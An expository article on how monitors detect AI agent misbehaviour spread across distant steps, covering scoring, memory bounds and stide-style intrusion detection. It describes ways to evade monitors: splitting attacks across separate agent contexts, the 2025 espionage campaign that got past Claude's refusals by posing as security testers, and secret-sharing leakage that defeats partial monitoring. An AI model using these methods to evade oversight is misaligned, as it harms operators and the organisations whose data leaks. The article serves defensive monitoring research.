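# Detecting agent misbehavior spread across widely separated steps of a long task

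## Harm that no single step shows, and how a monitor is scored

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies) that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next action. People step in rarely or not at all. Companies use agents to write software, handle correspondence and search through records, and a single task can take hundreds of steps.

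Agents sometimes do harm while carrying out a task. The cause may be a malicious person directing the work, instructions planted in a document, or aims the model picked up in training that its users do not share. Some harm is visible in a single action, as when an agent deletes a company's database. Other harm comes from several actions that are far apart and each look ordinary, so a checker that judges actions one at a time will pass them all. To catch this kind of harm, a monitor needs some memory of earlier actions. Engineers faced the question of how much to remember, and in what form, long before agents existed, when they worked on detecting computer break-ins and compressing data.

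### What a monitor reads, and when

A trajectory is the full record, in order, of an agent's actions, its messages and the results it received during one run. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) represents it as an alternating list of actions and observations, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ and so on, and each action-observation pair is a step. A monitor is a separate program or model that reads a trajectory and gives a suspicion score or an alarm.

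Monitors rarely see all the information about an agent's run. *SHADE-Arena*, by Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, tests sabotage by agents built on 2025 models. It gave the monitor the user's request, the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. It withheld the agent's standing instructions and a private scratchpad in which the agent could plan, and it did not tell the monitor which harmful side task to look for. The monitor therefore had to infer the agent's purpose from its visible behavior.

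A monitor can run at different times. By default, Kutasov and colleagues showed theirs the finished transcript once. In a variant, they showed it the whole conversation so far after every turn. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor checks a proposed action before it takes effect. Frequent checks require more reading if each one starts from the beginning. Over a run of 500 steps, a monitor that rereads the full history at every step reads about 250 times as much text as one that reads the transcript once at the end.

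### Thresholds and errors

The monitor flags a run when the run's score reaches a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall means very little without the false positive rate.

Kutasov and colleagues asked monitors for scores from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 80, because at that value their default monitor, Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless runs. The best monitor in their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could catch 80% of sabotage attempts only with a false positive rate above 20%. Those models are old now, but a false positive rate that high is still a problem when harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 runs, a monitor with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate flags 80 of the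 100 harmful runs and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 250 is real. With a false positive rate of 1%, the false alarms drop to 999, which a team of reviewers might be able to check.

Long runs make this harder, because every check is another chance to be wrong. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand, with independent errors, will raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of harmless 500-step runs. Errors on overlapping text tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the run. When Kutasov and colleagues had one monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the transcript after every turn instead of once at the end, it separated good runs from bad slightly better but also gave many more transcripts a high suspicion score. The best rule they tried for combining the scores took the highest one from the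 last fifth of the run, which cannot give early warning because it ignores all earlier scores.

Early warning matters because some actions, such as sending an email or leaking data, can't be undone. After a late alarm, the operator can still revoke passwords, close accounts and warn the people whose records got out, but an alarm before the last step can prevent the loss altogether. Recall does not measure this difference. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as recalled if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, whether the first or the last. The paper therefore adds a second measure, time-to-detect, which is the number of turns the attacker gets before the monitor flags a harmful one. An attack that the monitor stops at its first harmful turn scores zero, and one that it misses scores the full length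 of the run. To measure delay this way, someone has to mark where the harm begins and ends in each run, which is laborious and often debatable.

Dhodapkar and Pishori report timing as advance notice. Their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. Their runs had between 2 and 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3, so 3.7 steps is nearly half the average run. Their data can't show whether a similar method would give useful notice in a run of several hundred steps.

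### Four ways to spread one harm over many steps

The harm may come from the order of the steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent whose task is to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it found to a working file and sends the result, which still contains raw customer data, through an external email service. Reading and sending were both part of the job, and nothing would have leaked if the agent had sent its message before reading the records.

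The same study also tested a language model that judged each step of such runs alone, with no record of earlier steps. It flagged 52.6% of the violating runs and 38.2% of the safe ones. Flagging 38.2% of all runs at random would catch about 38% of the violating ones. The test had only 38 violating runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall is 37% to 68%, so its advantage over chance may be small.

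Harm can also come from *accumulation*. Suppose a company forbids its purchasing agent to pay one supplier more than $5,000 in total without a signature, and the agent pays that supplier $900 six times in one afternoon. The sixth payment brings the total to $5,400 and breaks the rule, although it looks exactly like the first. Bank regulators call this structuring when customers split a deposit to stay under a reporting limit. A monitor has to track the total paid to the supplier, but the order of the payments doesn't matter.

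*Matching* depends on a small detail. At step 12 the user tells the agent to send invoices to an address at a firm called Northfield. At step 400 the agent sends one to an address at "Northfeild". Sending invoices is the agent's job and the new address is plausible, so the only evidence of fraud is that two letters differ from the address the user gave. A monitor that recorded at step 12 only that the user had approved a supplier's address no longer has the exact spelling it needs for the comparison.

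The remaining pattern is *combination*, in which pieces that are harmless separately cause harm together. For example, one script packs a folder into an archive, another uploads archives every night, and a settings file sets the upload destination. Together they copy private records out of the company. The agent can write the three in any order, and different agents can write them in different sessions (stretches of work that each start without memory of earlier ones).

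Brown and colleagues built an attack of this type to test monitors. A coordinating model held the full objective, a hard cybersecurity exercise, and gave other agents narrow subtasks that it described as ordinary engineering. These agents never saw the objective, and a database collected their results for the coordinator. The coordinator was a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the exercises with a standard agent set-up. By directing these stronger agents, it solved 36.7% to 40%.

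For comparison, Brown and colleagues also ran an attack that split the task into pieces but kept them all in one agent's context. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught nearly all of these attacks, but only about 20% of those that spread the pieces over separate contexts. It tended to stop the single-context attacks while they were still gaining access to the target, whereas the others could complete essentially the whole intrusion before the monitor caught them. The monitor was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. A stronger one might detect fainter traces in each piece, but it would still have to judge each piece without the others.

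### A running example

A toy version of the *order* pattern is useful for comparing methods, because it strips away everything except the distance. Let every step be one of three symbols:

- **r**: the agent reads a confidential file
- **e**: the agent sends an external message
- **w**: any other work

The harm is an e that comes after an r without approval, with 50 w steps between them. An e with no earlier r is normal. Approval has no symbol of its own, since nobody grants any in these runs. Two runs then look like this:

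- Harmful: r, then 50 w's, then e
- Harmless: w, then 50 w's, then e

The last 51 symbols of the two runs are identical. The runs differ only at the first step, so a monitor that has lost that step by the time the agent proposes its message cannot tell them apart.

The most useful time to raise the alarm is after the agent proposes e but before the software sends it. An alarm at r would give more warning, but if most runs that read a confidential file never send anything outside, most of those alarms would be false, and the monitor would be blocking file reads, which are allowed. The toy example's symbols don't include amounts or addresses, so it cannot express *accumulation* of payments or *matching* of recipients.

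### The intrusion campaign of 2025

Attackers have already used the *combination* pattern outside the laboratory. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions. Anthropic's shorter announcement estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

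Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this training by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and by splitting the operation into what the announcement calls "small, seemingly innocent tasks". Each task looked legitimate in isolation. Each Claude instance worked on a fragment of the operation, while the attackers' own software tracked the attack's progress, moved it from phase to phase and pooled the results of many sessions.

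It is less clear how the defenders connected the fragments. Brown and colleagues describe Anthropic as piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic writes only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, after which investigators spent ten days mapping its extent and banning accounts as they found them. On either account, detection came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. The agent in this case was following people who deceived it. An agent with bad aims of its own would be a different problem in many respects, but in both cases a monitor has to detect harm from a record in which each step is acceptable on its own.

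### How long agents work now

Agents can now complete longer tasks than before. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

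According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few. The horizon also does not indicate how many steps an agent takes. The espionage case shows more directly how long an agent can work unaided. In the two examples Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours before a human review of two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours before a review of five to twenty minutes.

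Most published tests of monitors use much shorter runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's longest run had 25 steps, and a successful attempt at one of Kutasov and colleagues' main tasks took about 25 turns. Recall measured on runs this short is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect harm whose parts lie 400 steps apart.

### Distance and memory

The difficulty of a monitor's job depends on state as well as span. Span is the number of steps between the earliest and the latest step needed to recognise the harm. State is the summary of the past that a monitor carries from one step to the next. In the running example the span is 50, but the monitor only needs to remember whether the agent has read a confidential file, and this would still be true if the span were 5,000. With the altered address, the user may have approved the real address only three steps ago, but the monitor must store every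 letter of it. For the split payments, it must keep a running total for each supplier, however many payments there are. Scattered pieces of an attack are the most difficult case, because until the last piece arrives a monitor may have no way to tell which details of the earlier ones will matter.

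## What theory says about how much past a monitor needs

A monitor can look for harm by predicting what an honest agent would do next and raising the suspicion score when the agent does something else. Information theorists have studied this kind of prediction since the 1940s and have exact results on how much of the past it requires. A short window is often enough to predict well, but that doesn't mean it is enough to catch a rare harmful run.

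### Measuring what the past reveals

The entropy of a step measures how uncertain it is before it happens. If each possible symbol *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose an agent using the running example's alphabet picks every step independently, choosing w 98% of the time and r and e 1% of the time each. Each step then has an entropy of only about 0.16 bits, because w is nearly always the right guess.

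The conditional entropy of an agent's next step given its last *k* steps is the average uncertainty about the next step that remains after seeing those *k* steps. If an agent strictly alternates between reading a file and editing it, and starts with either one at random, its next step has 1 bit of entropy with no history and zero given the last step. Looking further back can lower the conditional entropy but can't raise it.

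In ordinary text, uncertainty about the next letter can keep falling as the reader sees thousands of earlier characters. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages and concluded that the uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the test with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On web pages, the uncertainty was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, though for poems it seemed to level off.

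The mutual information between past and future, written *I*, is the number of bits by which seeing the past reduces the uncertainty about everything still to come:

*I* = *H*(future) − *H*(future given past)

*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the first symbol of a sequence is random and every later symbol is a copy of it. With eight possible symbols, the mutual information *I* between the two parts of the sequence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits wherever one cuts it. Symbols 10,000 steps apart always match, yet a window of one step is enough to predict all the rest. Mutual information measures how much the past reveals about the future, not how far apart the matching symbols are.

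### Short windows predict well on average

A Markov model predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of preceding symbols, called its order. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) asked how much worse such a model predicts than an ideal predictor that sees the entire past. Both are given the true probabilities of the next symbol based on the symbols they can see.

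If the ideal predictor assigns probabilities *p* to the possible next symbols and the windowed predictor assigns *q*, the error at that step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). A predictor's log-loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The error is the number of bits per step by which the windowed predictor's log-loss exceeds the ideal predictor's.

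Sharan and colleagues proved that the best model with a window of *L* steps has an average error of at most *I*/*L*, where *I* is the amount of information the past contains about the future. A window of *I*/ε steps is therefore enough to bring the error down to ε. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), which produces its symbols from an unseen state that changes step by step, all of this information passes through the current state. One of *n* states can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, so a window of (log₂ *n*)/ε steps is enough. With 1,024 states, *I* is at most 10 bits, and an average error of 0.1 bit takes at most 100 steps.

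This calculation does not depend on how long an event's influence lasts. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with an HMM that repeats one fixed string of *n* bits forever. Its symbols stay linked over any distance, but a window on the order of log *n* bits is enough to predict accurately, because it usually identifies the current position in the string.

The proof relies on an exact relation. The windowed model's error relative to the ideal model equals the information that the next symbol contains about the older past, beyond what the window already provides. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) also derives this relation for forecasting. The error is zero only if the older past adds nothing once the window is given.

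If the sequence is divided into blocks of *L* steps, everything before a given block can reveal at most *I* bits about what follows. Each step in the block accounts for a share of those bits, equal to what it reveals about the steps before the block that earlier steps in the block had not already revealed. A window of *L* steps always reaches back at least to the block's start, so the windowed model has seen every earlier step in the block, and its error at each step is at most that step's share. The *L* errors therefore add up to at most *I*, and their average is at most *I*/*L*.

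No cleverer use of a short window would beat this ceiling by much. Sharan and colleagues describe a source that emits random bits and later repeats some of them. Suppose it emits 90 random bits, repeats the first 10, and starts again, and the predictor has a clock that shows its place in the cycle. With a window of 89 steps, the predictor never sees the bit that is about to be repeated. It has to guess all 10 repeated bits, which adds 1 bit of error each, or 0.1 bit per step over the cycle. With a window of 90 steps, the error drops to zero. Averaged over the cycle, *I* is 9 bits, so the theorem's ceiling for 89 steps is 0.101, almost exactly the true error. Every window from 1 to 89 steps has the same error here, so someone who lengthened the window one step at a time and watched the error would see no reason to continue.

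Data is a harder limit than window length. A Markov model of order *L* over *d* symbols needs a set of probabilities for each of the *d*ᴸ possible runs of *L* symbols. For the three-symbol alphabet and a window of 100 steps, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets. An HMM with 1,024 states and three symbols has only about a million parameters, so in principle it can be estimated from far less data. But Sharan and colleagues show that for some HMMs, every computationally efficient algorithm needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with log *n*/ε, provided a conjecture about certain logic problems holds. This is a worst case. Real agents repeat themselves, and most of the possible windows never occur, so a model that stores only the windows it has seen can work with much less data.

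The size of *I* for a real trajectory is also unclear. Chen and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half of a text reveals about the second half, in old books and in Wikipedia articles. The amount grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For sequences like these, *I* grows with length, so the *I*/ε window grows with the run. Agent transcripts may well behave the same way, since they are full of file names and copied output, but Chen and colleagues did not measure any. Reducing each step to a symbol from a short list lowers *I* but loses details such as addresses and amounts.

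### Why a good average can hide every harmful run

The theorem concerns average error, which can be low even if a model fails at the rare steps where harm occurs. Suppose that once in 10,000 steps, or once in twenty runs of 500 steps, a distant event determines which of two otherwise equally likely actions the agent takes. A model that no longer has access to that event has 1 bit of error at that step and none elsewhere. Its average error is only 0.0001 bits per step, even though it can only guess at the one step that matters.

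In the running example, a model with a 50-step window loses the r in the same way, and more training data cannot recover it.

Choosing models by their average error makes this worse. Suppose one model predicts ordinary work better by 0.001 bits per step and another picks up the rare one-bit dependency. Over 10,000 steps, the first model reduces total error by 10 bits and the second by 1 bit, so the first improves the average ten times as much. An average error of 0.1 bits per step, which looked respectable above, could mean a thousand missed one-bit dependencies over those 10,000 steps.

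Sharan and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, calling their theorem "a kind of negative result" about using average error to train and judge models where long-range structure is essential. They suggest scoring a model only at chosen steps or giving more credit for rare symbols, though they suspect their proof would extend to averages weighted toward rare symbols.

Later work on language models supports them. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) points out that standard training gives every token equal weight, although some need far more context than others. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for these tokens by comparing the probability a model gave each token when it had the full text with the probability it gave when it had only a short recent stretch, such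 as 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the distant text made a large difference for fewer than 10% of tokens. Perplexity, which is log-loss on a different scale, had almost no relation to models' scores on a long-document benchmark when computed over all tokens, but had a correlation of −0.96 with them when computed over the selected tokens alone (lower perplexity went with higher scores).

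A tester could use the same method to choose the steps on which to judge a monitor. But the method relies on a model that already uses distant text well, so the test would leave out any dependency that this model misses.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related failure for single symbols. The proof concerns copying strings of bits and covers a broad class of transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model copies one endless string with complete certainty at every length, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. The experiments compared a string of 0s with a string of 0s that ends in a 1. As the strings grew, their log-losses converged and the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. A small model trained for the task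 showed this trend, as did Google's Gemma 3 4B, with more noise. The misspelled "Northfeild" address is a harm of about this size, a couple of letters in a long and otherwise correct record.

### When a window can tell two runs apart

A test on single windows of length *k* can distinguish harmful runs from honest ones only if windows of that length have different probabilities in the two kinds of run. Cryptographers measure such differences by statistical distance, which *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) defines as half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's two probabilities, taken over all possible outcomes. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

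If a monitor judges each run by one window, its recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance. With a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 6%, however good the model behind the monitor. In the running example, when the agent proposes e, the distance between the two runs is 0 for a window of 51 steps and 1 for a window of 52. Intrusion-detection researchers use the term "minimal foreign sequence" for a sequence that never occurs in normal data even though all its shorter pieces do.

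Even when the distance is small, a monitor can add up slight evidence over many windows, but it must then keep the running total as state.

A monitor that reads only some of a run's steps can miss harm even if it chooses which steps to read instead of taking the most recent ones. Suppose the agent writes a 0 or a 1 at each of three steps, perhaps hundreds of steps apart. In honest runs the three bits are 000, 011, 101 or 110, with equal probability. In harmful runs they are 001, 010, 100 or 111, also with equal probability. Any two of the bits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11 in both kinds of run, so a monitor that reads only two can't tell the runs apart. A monitor that reads all three can, because the number of ones is even in an honest run and odd in a harmful one.

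The construction works for any number of steps *k*. The agent chooses *k* − 1 bits by fair coin flips and sets the last one to make the total even or odd. Any *k* − 1 of the steps have exactly the same distribution in both kinds of run, so a test on them flags harmful and honest runs equally often. A window that slides along the run raises the same number of alarms on average in both. (How the alarms fall together can differ, but a monitor that compares them across windows is again carrying state.)

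Cryptographers use the same idea, called secret sharing, to divide a secret among several people. In *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena*, Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues (2019) use error-correcting codes to construct pairs of distributions that are identical on every *k* positions but completely distinguishable on *k* + 1. *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (2026) explains that in a scheme built on such a pair, up to *k* people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. An agent could leak a password this way by posting several random-looking strings in different places. Anyone who combined all the strings, bit by bit, would recover the password, but a monitor that missed one string would learn nothing about the password's letters.

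Yet a monitor can detect the same pattern over a span of any length by keeping a single bit, which it flips each time the agent writes a 1. The monitor's designer must know in advance which steps to count. Learning that from examples is hard when some of the labels are wrong, and Sharan and colleagues base their data bound for small alphabets on this problem.

Few agents are likely to behave like this by accident. The pattern needs deliberate randomness, and parity is very sensitive to noise, as Sharan and colleagues note about their own constructions. One corrupted bit turns an even total into an odd one. Ordinary harm split into pieces tends to leave traces in them. For instance, the monitor that Brown and colleagues tested flagged attacks spread over separate contexts more often than honest work, which would be impossible if each piece looked exactly like an honest step.

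### How much state each pattern takes

The mutual information *I* gives only a minimum size for the state a monitor has to carry. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can't capture more mutual information than its stored state can hold, up to a constant factor and one token's worth of extra information. A state near that minimum may still be too small. Sharan and colleagues cite a result that, for some sequences, a summary of everything in the past that bears on the future must be exponentially longer than *I*.

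Both results are about predicting the whole future, but a monitor only has to distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. It can represent two pasts with the same state if each possible continuation is harmful after both or harmless after both. Grouping all pasts this way gives the number of states the monitor needs, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is its memory size in bits.

For the *order* pattern, pasts fall into two groups, those in which the agent has read a confidential file without approval and all others, so the monitor needs only one bit. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks security rules by the information a monitor must track to enforce them, from nothing to the full history. In between are rules that need only the set of past events, not their sequence. A surprising number of established rules are of this kind. One treats a program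 as a browser once it has opened a network connection, and from then on forbids it to read the user's files.

The monitor in the running example doesn't need to remember the order of past steps, because it checks the set when the agent proposes e, and any r in the set must have come earlier. Fong also shows that a set is not always enough. For example, a rule might permit only the sequences abcd and badc. After a and b, the set is the same in both cases, but the next permitted step is c if a came first and d if b came first. A monitor for this rule must therefore also store which of the two came first.

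To detect *accumulation*, a monitor needs a counter. For the $5,000 limit, a counter in whole dollars must distinguish 5,001 totals, which takes 13 bits per supplier. According to the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), counting *m* items takes about log *m* bits, so a run twice as long needs one more bit.

The count takes much more memory if repeats don't add to it. Suppose an agent may open the records of at most 200 different customers. The monitor has to store which customers it has already counted. The straightforward way takes one bit per customer in the database, or 125 kilobytes for a million customers, which is still very little for a modern computer. If an approximate count is good enough, the notes describe randomised methods whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers and of the length of the stream.

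For *matching*, a monitor can store the value itself, which takes about 240 bits for a 30-character email address. If it only has to check whether two addresses are the same, it can store less. According to *Space Lower Bounds for Online Pattern Matching* (2011), comparing two *m*-bit strings with a small chance of error takes a message of about log *m* bits, which acts as a short fingerprint of the first string. But a fingerprint can't expose a near-copy of an earlier address, because it shows only that the two addresses differ, and a genuine new supplier's address would differ too.

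All this assumes that the designer has decided in advance what the monitor should store. That assumption is a problem in the *combination* pattern. A designer who already suspects a nightly copy of private records can have the monitor watch for an archive script, an upload job and an outside destination, which takes three bits of memory. Without that suspicion, the monitor may need far more memory.

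Theorists formalize this difficulty as a problem called INDEX. Alice holds a string of *M* bits and sends Bob a single message, without knowing which position he will be asked about. Bob then receives a position and must name the bit there. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) states the standard result that, for any fixed error rate below one half, the message's length must be proportional to *M*, even if Alice and Bob share random numbers.

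A monitor that reads a trajectory once is in the same position, because when it reaches step 400, all it has from the earlier steps is its state after step 399. If those steps settled 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and step 400 may depend on any one of them, the monitor must store at least 531 bits to be right about each fact 90% of the time, however it compresses them. That is a small amount of storage, but the same proportion, about 53%, applies to the contents of every file and message the agent has handled.

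Real details are more predictable than independent coin flips, and a good guess about which ones matter can greatly reduce the state a monitor must keep. The bound also applies only to a monitor that reads the past once. Disk space is cheap, so an operator can save the full log and let the monitor reread early steps. At step 400, the monitor then has to choose which of the 399 earlier steps to reread.

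## Fixed windows over recent actions

The simplest monitor compares only the last few steps of a run with steps from harmless runs. Security researchers built monitors of this kind in the 1990s to detect break-ins on Unix computers, then argued for years about how many steps the window should hold. Their monitors read system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another process. Like an agent's trajectory, a trace of system calls is a long list of actions, most of them ordinary.

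Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues began this work in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They noticed that a program's complete list of system calls varies from run to run, but the same short patterns recur. To record normal behavior, they sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a mail program, which produced over 1.5 million calls. Virtually no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. They expected a break-in to make the program behave unusually, producing short patterns that the monitor had never seen.

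Their first detector stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, for example that a "read" can come one call after an "open". The later version that most researchers adopted, stide (sequence time-delay embedding), stores whole sequences. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) describes stide in detail and compares it with other methods.

### How stide works

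Stide has a training stage (steps 1 and 2) and a detection stage (steps 3 and 4):

1. Slide a window of *k* calls over traces of normal behavior, moving one call at a time.
2. Store every distinct sequence that appears in the window.
3. Slide the same window over a new trace and mark each sequence that is not in the store as a mismatch.
4. Count the mismatches among the last 20 windows, and raise an alarm if the count reaches a threshold.

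Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) give a small example with *k* = 3 in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. The normal trace is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap (mmap maps a file into memory). It has five windows, but the first and last are the same, so the store holds four sequences: open-read-mmap, read-mmap-mmap, mmap-mmap-open and mmap-open-read.

Now suppose a new trace differs in one place, with mmap instead of read as the sixth call:

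| Window | Calls | In the store? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | yes |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | yes |
| 4 | mmap, open, mmap | no |
| 5 | open, mmap, mmap | no |

Two of the five windows are mismatches, and the single changed call caused both. In a longer trace, one changed call can affect up to *k* windows.

The local count in step 4 reduces false alarms. An isolated mismatch may be a harmless sequence that was missing from the training data, whereas the intrusions that Warrender and colleagues studied produced mismatches in clusters. But the count covers only the last 20 windows, so two mismatches 300 steps apart never fall in the same count.

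Stide also ignores the arguments of each call, such as which file the program opens. A version for agents that recorded only the name of each tool could not detect the misspelled "Northfeild" address, however long its window. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss some attacks for similar reasons. For example, an intruder who uses another person's account may cause no unusual calls in the programs they monitored.

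### Why six?

Hofmeyr and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 30 calls. One attack, decode, went undetected at every length below six, and above that the length made little difference. They concluded that six or slightly more was best, and used 10 to leave a margin. Other researchers also used six, although nobody could explain what was special about it. One group was surprised to find that a window of two detected the attacks it tested just as well.

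Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, set out to explain the number six. They first repeated the experiment on the original data, published by the University of New Mexico. They scored windows both with stide's yes-or-no match and with Hofmeyr and colleagues' measure, which counts the positions where a sequence differs from the nearest stored one. With both methods, one recording of the decode attack gave no signal until the window reached six calls.

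A fixed window can miss a minimal foreign sequence, which is an unseen sequence whose shorter pieces are all familiar. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* (Li and Das, 2004) gives a small example. If the normal trace is aba and the new trace is ababa, then bab is a minimal foreign sequence, because ba and ab both occur in the normal trace but bab doesn't. Checking the new trace with a window of two reveals nothing unfamiliar, but a window of three reveals bab.

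Li and Das state, as a general theorem, that stide can detect an intrusion if and only if its window is at least as long as the intrusion's shortest minimal foreign sequence. A longer window that contains an unseen sequence is itself unseen, so it still produces a mismatch. A shorter window can't produce one, because every unseen sequence contains a minimal foreign sequence, and none in the intrusion is short enough to fit in the window.

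Tan and Maxion then searched the attack recordings for minimal foreign sequences. In ten of the 11 sendmail recordings they list, the shortest such sequence had length two. The remaining recording, of the decode attack, contained only one, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The well-known window length of six came from this sequence. A second recording of the same attack contained minimal foreign sequences of length two, so with the two recordings joined into one, a window of two would have been enough.

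The best window length therefore depends on the attack. Tan and Maxion point out that normal data contains no foreign sequences, so it may be impossible to choose the length from normal data alone. A designer who has only harmless runs to train on can't know how long the window must be to catch a new attack.

There is also some doubt about whether stide really detected the decode attack. Tan and Maxion knew of no analysis showing that the attack had caused the six-call sequence. The sequence might have been harmless behavior missing from the training data, in which case the alarm was correct only by luck. With a window of six, the sequence also causes only one mismatch, which a detector that requires several mismatches close together would ignore. Warrender and colleagues used a threshold of six mismatches in 20 windows when they compared false positive rates. At that threshold, stide would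 need a window of 11 calls to flag the recording, since six different windows of that length contain the sequence.

### A detector that uses probabilities

Stide ignores how often a sequence occurs in its training data. Tan and Maxion compared it with a detector based on a Markov model, which uses these frequencies. They generated a million symbols of training data from an alphabet of eight. About 98% of it consisted of the sequence 1 to 8 repeated. They then inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into test data and ran both detectors with windows of 2 to 15.

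Stide detected an inserted sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. The Markov detector found every inserted sequence at every window length, even a nine-symbol sequence with a window of two.

The Markov detector could flag the inserted sequences without seeing them whole because they were built from pieces that were rare in the training data. Tan and Maxion chose rare pieces because they expected the detector to flag them. If the pieces had been common, a short window would have contained little evidence of the anomaly. The rest of the test data contained only common sequences, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the detector would flag rare but harmless behavior. Warrender and colleagues had tested a similar approach on real programs, using a version of stide that also counted very rare sequences as mismatches. It consistently did worse than plain stide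 and the two other methods they tested, one of which used hidden Markov models.

### Can normal data reveal the right length?

A year before *Why 6?*, Lee and Xiang proposed a way to choose the window length without attack data (*Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection*, 2001). They measured the conditional entropy of the last call in a window given the calls before it. On the sendmail traces, this entropy fell as the window grew and became very small at a length of six or seven. They also trained a classifier to predict the last call from the earlier ones, and its error rate on normal traces fell in much the same way.

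If entropy tracks accuracy, a designer can compute entropy for each window length, which is usually much faster than training a detector for each. In Lee and Xiang's data, a window of 14 was more accurate than one of six, but the time to check each call grew in proportion to the window's length. They suggested choosing the length with the best ratio of accuracy to checking time.

Tan and Maxion disputed this explanation for stide's window length of six. They built 11 pairs of training and test data, ranging from perfectly regular to completely random, and added to each test set one symbol that was absent from the training data. Stide detected it every time with no false alarms, so the regularity of the data made no difference. The test was easy, since a symbol that never occurs in training can be detected with any window length.

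Their other experiment is more damaging. They generated two streams of random symbols, one of 100,000 and one of 500,000, with an alphabet of 53 to match the largest number of different calls in the New Mexico data. Earlier symbols in a random stream don't help predict the next one, so the true conditional entropy is log₂ 53, or about 5.7 bits, at every length. The measured value still dropped to zero at length six, and the curve strongly resembled Lee and Xiang's.

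The drop came from too little data. There are 53⁵, or about 418 million, possible runs of five symbols. Even in the longer stream, more than 99% of the five-symbol runs that occur appear only once. Each of those runs is followed by just one symbol in the data, so the formula treats that symbol as perfectly predictable. The largest sendmail file that Lee and Xiang used had only about 98,000 calls, so their curve could have dropped for the same reason.

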